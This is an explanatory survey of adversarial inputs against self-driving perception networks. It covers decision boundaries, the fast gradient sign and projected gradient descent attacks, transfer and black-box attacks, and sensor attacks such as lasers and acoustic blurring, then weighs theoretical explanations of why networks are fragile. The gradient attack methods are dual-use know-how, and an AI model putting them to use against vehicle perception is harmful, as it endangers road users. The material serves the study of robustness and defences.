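# Adversarial inputs and the decision boundaries of end-to-end driving perception networks

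## What driving perception networks learn and what an adversarial input is

Self-driving cars recognise traffic signs, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians with deep neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A deep network computes its output in many successive stages, called layers. These networks are accurate on ordinary images, but someone can make them give a wrong answer by changing an image by a small, carefully chosen amount, even though a person would see the same thing as before. The changed image is called an adversarial input or, in most of the literature, an "adversarial example".

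Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list the driving tasks that this weakness threatens, including sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation, processing lidar (laser distance) data and predicting other vehicles' paths. Researchers still disagree about why such small changes are enough to cause errors. One suspected cause is how these networks get their features, the patterns they extract from an image before classifying it. Modern networks learn features from raw sensor data instead of using measurements designed by engineers, as older systems did.

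A colour picture of a stop sign, cropped from a frame from a car's front camera, might be 64 pixels wide and 64 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the picture is a list of 12,288 numbers, which we can call x. A sign recogniser computes a score from x for each kind of sign it can identify, and its answer is the kind with the highest score.

### Designed features and learned features

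For a long time engineers designed the first half of that calculation, and one well-known design is the histogram of oriented gradients. At each pixel, the program measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically, which gives the strength and direction of any edge there. It then divides the picture into square cells, typically 8 by 8 pixels, and tallies the edge directions within each cell in nine bins, counting strong edges more than faint ones. Finally, it groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and rescales each block's tallies to a common size, so that a sign gives roughly the same numbers in shadow as in sunlight.

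For the stop sign this makes 64 cells and 49 blocks, with 36 numbers per block, or 1,764 numbers in all. The octagon appears in them as strong tallies in four edge directions along the rim. A linear classifier then computes a score for each class by multiplying each of the 1,764 numbers by a weight specific to that class and adding up the results. Training sets only these weights, so it cannot recover useful information that the histogram leaves out, such as the sign's red color.

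A convolutional network starts from the 12,288 pixel values instead. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on, until the last layers combine the results into class scores. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether raising each weight would increase or decrease the error on a training image, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The early filters often become edge detectors similar to the histogram's, without anyone designing them that way.

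*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), a paper by engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA, points out that learned features had been in commercial use for over twenty years before they became widespread. They replaced hand-designed features after large labelled image collections became available and graphics processors made training on them fast. Convolution keeps the number of weights manageable, because the same small filter scans the whole picture. Learned features also make it easier to add a new kind of sign, because an engineer can collect pictures of it instead of inventing a new measurement.

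Learned features are hard to interpret. An engineer can explain what an older feature, such as a count of vertical edges, means, but a number deep inside a trained network usually has no such plain description. This also makes it hard to predict which changes to the picture will disturb that number. The older features are not necessarily harder to fool just because they are easier to interpret, so that has to be tested by experiment.

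### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

End-to-end learning means training all the stages of a network together, from raw sensor data to output, with no features designed by hand. In driving, people use the phrase in two ways, depending on which output they mean.

In the narrower use, the output is a perception result, such as a "stop" label, a box around a pedestrian or an outline of the lane. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey, describes the leading driving systems of its day as combinations of many separate models that detect signs and cars, segment lanes, estimate motion and track other traffic. Each model may learn its features from pixels, but other software uses the models' outputs to decide whether to brake.

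In its wider use, "end-to-end driving" means a self-contained system that maps sensory input directly to actions such as a steering angle, as the same survey defines it. "Sensor-to-control network" is a clearer name, and it also covers networks that output a speed or a planned path.

End-to-end driving dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a car on public roads with a small neural network. A later project called DAVE drove a radio-controlled car down a junk-filled alley, crashing about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. NVIDIA's 2016 system, DAVE-2, made the approach look practical. Its network took the image from a single front camera and, after a fixed normalisation step, passed it through five convolutional layers and three further layers to produce one number, the inverse of the turning radius. It learned from about 72 hours of recorded human driving.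 To teach it to recover from mistakes, the engineers added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Bojarski and colleagues trained DAVE-2 with the human steering angle as the only training signal. Its early layers learned to respond to road outlines, even though the training data had no labels for road edges. They also acknowledge that such a network cannot be cleanly divided into a part that extracts features and a part that steers. DAVE-2 had no output for braking, and its training frames came only from stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane, so it had no opportunity to learn what a stop sign means.

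Later designs restore some structure. The 2017 survey already mentions a network that first estimates a few quantities a person can interpret, such as the distance to surrounding cars. Jointly trained systems go further by keeping separate modules for perception and planning. These modules exchange internal feature values instead of finished labels, and training adjusts them together, using errors in the planned path to correct the perception layers as well. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests two such research systems, Transfuser and Interfuser.

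Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that by 2026 the field had settled into two families. One is specialised modular systems of the kind just described. The other is single large models, chiefly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and text such as a route instruction and output a driving action or a path. Both families now use the Transformer, the network design behind current chatbots, in which any part of the input can affect how the network processes any other part. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this gives the two families a common weakness.

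### The decision boundary

Return to the plain sign recogniser, and write $f_i(x)$ for the score that it gives to class $i$. The decision boundary between two classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs on which the two scores are equal:

$$D_{(i,j)} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)\}$$

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines the decision boundary this way. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) add a missing condition, that the tied scores must be the highest. If a picture of a stop sign gets 0.96 for "stop" and 0.01 each for "give way" and "no entry", the last two scores are equal, but the network's answer is nowhere near changing.

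The stop sign picture is a point in a space with 12,288 dimensions, one for each number in the list. The boundary is a surface in that space with one dimension fewer. The recogniser outputs "stop" on one side of it and something else on the other. The picture's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary, and the shorter the margin, the smaller the change needed to make an adversarial input. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) states that the shortest step to the boundary meets it at a right angle. Many researchers use "adversarial perturbation" to mean this shortest step.

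A perturbation is any change $\delta$ added to the input, giving $x + \delta$. Its size is usually measured in one of two ways. The first is the largest change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. A limit of 8/255 allows all 12,288 input values to change, each by at most 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The second is the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

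Euclidean length and the largest change to any single value can give very different accounts of how big a change is. Shifting every value in the stop sign picture by 8 levels, like a faint haze, gives a Euclidean length of about 3.5. Turning a black patch of 2 by 2 pixels white, like a tiny sticker, gives about the same length, but the largest single change is far greater, at 1, the maximum possible. Neither measure models human eyesight. Tilting the sign by a few degrees produces a large change by both, though any driver would call it the same sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the per-value limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and name better measures of perceptual similarity as a task for future research.

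*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial input as one that looks natural but was made from a real input by a small, well-crafted perturbation in order to get a wrong output. Mud on a sign may also cause an error, but it is not adversarial because nobody designed it to do so. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "speed limit 80" in place of "stop". Older security papers such as *Wild Patterns* (2017) call these attacks error-generic and error-specific.

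Unlike a sign recogniser, a sensor-to-control network has no built-in decision boundary where two class scores are equal, because it outputs a steering angle. Zeng and colleagues count an attack as successful when the planned path moves by more than a preset threshold. This criterion is reasonable, but the researcher has to choose where a harmless deviation becomes a wrong answer. Success rates for the two kinds of network are therefore not directly comparable.

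### How researchers found the effect

Security researchers were the first to study adversarial inputs, in problems such as spam filtering. Spammers had long evaded filters by adding innocent words to their messages, but the early theory of such evasion covered only linear classifiers and a few related types. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) gave a method for nonlinear classifiers as well, including neural networks. The attacker uses the gradient of the classifier's score to find the direction in which the score falls fastest, then moves the input that way in small steps until it crosses the decision boundary, keeping it within a set distance of its starting point.

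The researchers altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, whose features were counts of designer-chosen keywords. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. The neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but mostly because their score was almost flat in many places, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow. The attack worked much better when the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, which shows that failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that none exists.

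Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks for images and named it "adversarial examples". They had expected that very small changes to a correctly classified picture would not change a good network's label. To test this, they looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network give a picture a label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. One figure shows assorted photographs, barely altered, all of which the network AlexNet labels as an ostrich.

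The same paper also compares adversarial changes with random noise. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Ordinary testing on noisy images will rarely find a harmful direction, which may be why the effect went unnoticed for so long.

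Later papers often credit Szegedy's group alone with discovering adversarial inputs. The group deserves that credit for imperceptible changes and deep image networks, but less so for the idea of following a gradient across the decision boundary.

### Two gradient attacks

The search that Szegedy's group used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

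$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the stop sign picture, $y$ is its correct label, "stop", and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which stay fixed. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x L$, is a list of 12,288 numbers, each the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change to any pixel value. The formula moves every pixel value up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss changed linearly with the pixel values, no other change within the limit would raise it more.

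Training uses backpropagation to find how the loss depends on the weights, then changes the weights to reduce the loss. The attack uses the same calculation to find how the loss depends on the picture, then changes the picture to increase the loss, so it needs no special equipment. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image can record.

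A real network's loss does not rise in a straight line, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The picture after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, usually a fraction of $\varepsilon$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, so $x + S$ contains every picture within the limit around the original. Whenever a step leads outside that set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point. With the per-value limit, this means trimming any pixel value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ so that it differs from the original by exactly $\varepsilon$. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step and can start again from different random points within the limit, keeping the most damaging result.

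Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their evidence comes from two datasets of very small images, and they acknowledge that there could be isolated, more damaging points that gradients do not lead to. Yan and Yin call the method the de facto effective gradient-based attack in practice.

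The usual measure based on such attacks is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. Suppose a recogniser classifies 980 of 1,000 sign pictures correctly, and an attack limited to 8/255 causes errors on 700 of those 980. Its accuracy is 98% and its robust accuracy is 28%. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when the limit is stated, and the measured value is an upper bound because a better attack could lower it. The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial inputs generated against it during training.

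### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain $\theta$, so they assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights. In a black-box attack, the internals are hidden. Some black-box methods send the target many trial inputs and observe the scores or final answers it returns. Others don't use the target until the attack itself. The attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial inputs against it, and hopes they transfer, meaning that they also work on the target.

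Early studies already showed that adversarial inputs can transfer, meaning that inputs made against one model also fool another. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the original detectors had, and got malicious PDFs past those detectors almost as often as with full knowledge of them. Szegedy and colleagues got more uneven results with digits. Digits made against a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a network with 100 units 20.3% of the time, but digits made against the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network, so transfer is real, but the uneven rates mean an attacker cannot count on it.

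Zeng and colleagues object that attacks built on repeated queries are too slow for a moving vehicle. That is true of an attack computed on the spot, but someone who owns a car of the same model could run the queries beforehand. Their own method works in what they call a gray-box setting. It uses gradients from the target's Transformer component but not from the modules that reason about the scene and plan the path. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither see the model's weights nor query it, which is probably closer to the position of a stranger at the roadside.

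### Attacks on the sensor itself

Some attacks on a car's perception have nothing to do with decision boundaries. A strong laser aimed at the camera turns the image of a stop sign into a white blot. Neither a person nor any recogniser could find the sign in it, whether the recogniser's features were engineered or learned. Jamming a lidar and covering a lens are attacks of the same kind. These attacks are serious threats, but they reveal nothing about what a network has learned, and the remedies are shielding, spare sensors and a safe way of stopping.

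Showing the recorded image to a person separates most cases. If the person still reads "stop" but the network's output is wrong, the fault lies in the learned boundary. If the person can't read it either, the attack destroyed the information before the image reached the network.

Some attacks on hardware fall in between. Sahu and colleagues simulate one that blurs the picture by using sound waves to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, and another that uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips to the picture. They also test a digital attack that adds ghost objects through small, bounded changes to the image, and report that driving scores in simulation fell by up to 99%. A network may fail to recognise a lightly blurred stop sign that a person can still read easily. This is a failure of recognition, although nobody steered the image towards a decision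 boundary. If the blur is heavy enough, a person can't read the sign either. Such results are therefore evidence about learned features only after someone has checked that a person could still recognise what the network missed.

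## Mathematical arguments for boundaries close to ordinary inputs

A change too small to see can move an ordinary photograph across a decision boundary. Researchers have offered four main mathematical arguments for why the boundary is so close to ordinary inputs. Some apply only to certain kinds of classifier, while others apply to every possible classifier and so give no reason to think that features learned from raw data are the cause.

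### Small changes that add up

The simplest argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and begins with a linear classifier. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of a single weighted sum, the score, decides between them. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, where $w$ is the list of weights. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the best attack raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. All the effects then push the score the same way:

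$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Each extra value adds a term to the sum on the right, but the limit on each change stays the same.

A 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker moves each value by 1/255, choosing the directions so that all the effects on the score add up. The score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 0.015. The aligned change has 388 times the effect of the random one, although both have the same largest change and the same Euclidean length. If ordinary images score around 2 or 3 on either side of zero, the aligned change reverses nearly every answer and the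 random change almost none. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast with handwritten digits.

It also explains why training on noisy images does little to protect a network from attack. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel. The network still misread 86.2% of digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the harmful direction.

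Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Engineers prefer components that respond linearly over wide ranges because they make networks easier to train. When the researchers changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the attack direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and wrong answers filled long, unbroken stretches rather than scattered pockets.

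The same idea could explain transfer. If networks trained for one task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, a perturbation in one direction would fool them all. On inputs that both a deep network and a linear classifier got wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The same comparison between the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, gave only 54.3%. The radial basis function network's average confidence was also only 1.2% on the attacked digits it got wrong, against 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep models with the same property, but every version that resisted attack fitted even its training data badly.

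The argument is weak because it leaves out the size of the ordinary score. Suppose all 150,528 weights are +0.01, so that the classifier separates bright pictures from dark ones. The aligned attack still shifts the score by 5.9, but raising the brightness of the whole picture from 0.4 to 0.6 shifts it by about 301. Most bright pictures therefore lie too far from the boundary for the attack to change their class. Accumulation is dangerous only when the contributions from an ordinary picture largely cancel, leaving a score that is small compared with the sum of the absolute weights. The formula does not show why training would produce such weights.

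The step from linear classifiers to deep networks is also open to dispute. A network made of the usual piecewise-linear units divides the space of pictures into regions, and its scores are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because small effects can still accumulate into a steady climb in the score across many regions if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. Still, the result rules out treating a deep network as one fixed list of weights.

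Deep networks do not have to be this fragile. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that stays constant around each training picture while giving different pictures different answers. A linear classifier cannot represent such a function, and ordinary training does not require a deep network to learn one.

The formula does not depend on where the input values came from. Biggio and colleagues got malicious files past linear detectors that used hand-chosen features. Raw data does supply more values to add up, with 12,288 in the small stop sign picture and 1,764 in its histogram of edge directions. But having fewer features does not prove a system safe, because the attacker changes pixels rather than histogram entries, and the histogram's rescaling step can magnify a small change in a flat part of the picture.

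### Accuracy bought with weak signals

Why would training spread weight over thousands of values that each reveal very little? Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give an answer in the form of an artificial classification problem. It has two equally common classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. It also has many weak features, say 10,000 of them, each following a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean that leans very slightly towards the label:

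$$x_2, \dots, x_{10001} \sim \mathcal{N}(0.03\,y,\ 1)$$

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses the strong feature alone.

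If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and accuracy falls to about 0.1%, even though the shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues call the weak features non-robust because they predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse them.

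A more sophisticated classifier does not escape. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of unchanged inputs, its robust accuracy against this attack is at most

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\, e = 19e$$

So a classifier that is 99% accurate keeps at most 19% under attack, and one that is 96% accurate keeps at most 76%.

This happens because the attack makes inputs from one class look like unusual inputs from the other. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong, while the weak features taken together are nearly always right. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1% must get at least four-fifths of those inputs right, so it has to follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses its weak features. The result is indistinguishable from an ordinary input from the other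 class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier misclassifies it at least four-fifths of the time. These inputs make up 95% of the total, so the ones it gets right are at most a fifth of 95%, or 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class.

A different training objective would help, but more data would not, because the conflict is in the problem itself. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are slightly stronger than in this example, a support vector machine, a standard way of training a linear classifier, reaches over 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs but less than 1% under attack. With adversarial training, the same machine relies on the strong feature and reaches 95% on both.

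They also looked for the pattern in real data by training linear classifiers on handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Standard training could also produce a robust classifier when it was given only the pixels most correlated with the label. As they added more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This suggests that a training procedure that may use every raw input can gain accuracy but lose robustness. The size of this trade-off in modern networks has to be measured in trials of defences.

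The model can also explain why adversarial inputs transfer between classifiers. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of the same problem will rely on the same weak features, so the same shift causes both to misclassify the input.

The argument is limited because, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, they built the problem so that no classifier could be both robust and more than 99% accurate. Human vision suggests that object recognition allows both, though they reply that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may produce one that uses the weak signals.

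Averaging also works this well only if the weak features have independent noise. If the noise in any two of them has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.01 to about 0.1. The average is then right only about 62% of the time, which makes the strong feature much more reliable. Adding more weak features would hardly help. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated far more strongly than this. A network could still combine pixels into many nearly independent patterns, but only experiments can show whether it does.

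The model applies equally to hand-designed features. A designer who supplied 10,000 weak measurements would create the same problem. Supplying only the strong one would avoid it but reduce accuracy by nearly five points. Raw data matters in this argument because it lets training find weak signals that no designer would have thought to measure.

### Most of the volume lies near a boundary

The geometric argument does not depend on how the classifier was built. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat a classifier only as a division of image space into regions, one for each label, and ask how far a typical point in a region can be from its boundary.

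A simple example is a classifier that sorts images of pure static by whether their average brightness is above or below 0.5. Each image has 12,288 values, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. With so many independent values, the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.0026. Raising or lowering every value by 0.009, a little over 2 of the 256 brightness levels, is therefore enough to move almost any of these images across the boundary. The Euclidean length of that change is about 1, while the longest diagonal of the space is about 111, so nearly all of the space lies within a thin layer around the boundary.

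Changing the shape of the boundary would not help much, because of isoperimetric inequalities. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains them first in the plane, where a disc gains the least area of all shapes of equal area when you add a border of fixed width. For points that follow a bell curve in many dimensions, the shape that gains least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. Even a half-space containing half the points soon takes in nearly all of them as its border widens. Shafahi and colleagues extended this result from bell curves to the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

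Their theorem concerns any class $c$ to which the classifier gives at most half of the cube. Let $P$ be the probability that a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or lies within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a picture with a different answer. Then

$$P \ \ge\ 1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This version is from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original exponent. $U_c$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube and grows as the class concentrates in a smaller part.

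The proof starts with the set of inputs that the classifier does not label "stop", which fills at least half of the cube. Adding a border of width $\varepsilon$ enlarges this set, and the inequality gives a minimum volume for the enlarged set. The rest of the cube contains only "stop" inputs that are more than $\varepsilon$ from any input with a different label, and its volume is therefore at most the fraction in the formula. The share of stop sign pictures in this region is at most its volume times the highest density, $U_c$.

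With $U_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $P \ge 99.3\%$ for every possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound for attacks that change a few values by any amount. For an evenly spread class in 12,288 dimensions, changing about 300 values (2.4%) would be enough for 99.9% of pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the geometric argument to targeted attacks. The isoperimetric inequality on the cube implies that reaching a label that fills a thousandth of the volume takes a Euclidean distance about 1.2 greater than reaching one that fills half.

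The bound is much weaker for the measure most used in experiments, the largest change to any single value. With a limit of 8/255 and $U_c = 1$, the right-hand side is about −4, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. This weakness comes from requiring the bound to hold for every classifier, not from a flaw in the proof. For example, a classifier might only check whether one particular value is above 0.5. Changing every value by up to 8/255 can reverse its answer only when that one value is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of static pictures.

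The larger difficulty is $U_c$, because road scenes look nothing like static and a class of real pictures occupies a minute part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues recognise this and prove that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how easily classifiers can be fooled. If each pixel in a set of small digit images is replaced with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the number of values quadruples. The distance needed to fool every possible classifier exactly doubles, but so does the length of each picture as a vector, so the relative distance is unchanged. The extra dimensions confine the class to a smaller share of the cube, which raises $U_c$ enough to cancel the fall in the exponential.

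Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn this observation into a condition on the data by proving that if a robust classifier exists, nearly all of at least one class must lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, removing an outer layer of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 12,288 dimensions leaves less than $10^{-53}$ of its volume. The part of any region that small perturbations cannot push across the boundary is similarly tiny, and most pictures of the class must lie inside it. This prevents robust classification of a class spread evenly over the cube, but not of a class already concentrated in that part.

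Two classes could occupy the same small set, so a small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that images of one class rarely fall within $2\varepsilon$ of the sets where the other classes lie. There is then a robust classifier that gives each class's label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of that class's set.

They also construct a case in which the spherical version of Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous even though a robust classifier exists. One class lies in a small cap around a fixed point, with its distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The bound is vacuous because the density of the first class rises without limit towards the centre of the cap. A flat cut along the rim of the cap is a robust classifier, because a step of 0.01 can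 move only the outer tenth of the first class across it, and in high dimensions almost none of the second class lies near the cap.

The earlier theorem remains true for classes that are sufficiently spread out, and Pal and colleagues do not claim to have refuted it. Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply and suggested adding a little noise to every pixel, which gives a thin class a positive volume. But with noise of only a few brightness levels, that volume still shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, so adding noise recovers very little of the bound.

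To see which case real photographs resemble, we can use the volumes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated for pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and computer-generated images. For each class, they fitted a box around the examples, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most, and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in a picture. At 64 by 64 pixels, the size of our stop sign, the average $\lambda$ was 1.82 for the seeds, 1.53 for the food and 2.02 for the generated images, and it rose with resolution in all three collections. With $\lambda = 1.53$, the bound gives a positive probability only for changes that shift a typical value by about 70% of the full brightness range, which would destroy the picture. The same researchers' attacks typically needed shifts of between 0.1% and 1%.

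These volume estimates are rough, because the seed collection had 300 original photographs per class, which the researchers multiplied a hundredfold by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. New photographs of the same seeds might fall outside the box. But an estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor before the bound applied to small perturbations. Real pictures probably occupy exponentially small volumes, in which case the concentration theorem neither predicts adversarial inputs nor rules them out. The researchers also found attacks easier at higher resolution, so something other than this theorem must explain that.

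### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) give four possible reasons why training has not found a robust classifier for real pictures. There may be no such classifier, finding one may take too much data, it may be impossible for any efficient algorithm to find one even with enough data, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. They argue against a shortage of data as the explanation and show that a computational barrier is possible.

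Their argument about data starts with an imagined list of candidate classifiers that includes a robust one for every version of the problem that might arise. A learner tests each candidate on the training examples, counts an error wherever any allowed perturbation would make the answer wrong, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data needed. But testing them all may take exponential time, since the list may be exponentially long.

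Robustness does need more data in some problems. Bubeck and colleagues discuss one by Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers, in which a single example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the dimension. Bubeck and colleagues reply that even this growth is modest. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) has since proved that, in the standard theory of learning from examples, robust learning takes no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case over all data distributions, up to a constant factor. Schmidt's problem is compatible with this result, because a robust learner can need more data than an ordinary one on a particular distribution without needing more in the worst case.

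To analyze computation, Bubeck and colleagues use the statistical query model, in which an algorithm uses data only through averages. The algorithm specifies a function of an example and its label and receives the function's average over the data, with a small error. The model covers most training methods in use, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, since a gradient is an average over examples.

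They then build a problem that defeats all such algorithms, using two distributions of a single number. Both match a bell curve in their mean, variance and many similar averages, but each puts almost all of its probability on its own set of short intervals. The two sets interleave, with gaps between the intervals. They then choose a few hidden directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. Along these directions, one class follows the first distribution and the other class follows the second. In all other directions, both classes are bell-curve noise.

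Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, so a robust classifier exists, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to identify it. An algorithm that doesn't know the directions will find that almost every average is the same for both classes. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices of hidden directions, and each query rules out only a tiny fraction of them. An algorithm in the statistical query model therefore needs an exponential number of queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

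So far the problem is hard with or without an attacker. The last step adds one more input value, equal to 0 for one class and to a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can use this value to classify every input correctly, and ordinary training finds such a classifier quickly. But an attacker who may move inputs by more than $\rho$ can erase the difference. The resulting problem is easy to learn without an attacker and has a robust solution, although no efficient algorithm of this kind can find that solution, or even a robust classifier noticeably better than guessing.

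In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a designer could withhold the weak features and still train on a strong one, but withholding the fragile value here would leave nothing that an efficient algorithm could learn. Choosing features carefully can therefore protect a classifier only if something robust and learnable remains. A designer who already knew the hidden directions could supply them.

The robust classifier in this construction tolerates only perturbations that are small compared with the length of the inputs. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) removed that limitation with a problem whose robust classifier tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. They also replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption. If that assumption holds, the hardness extends to all efficient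 algorithms.

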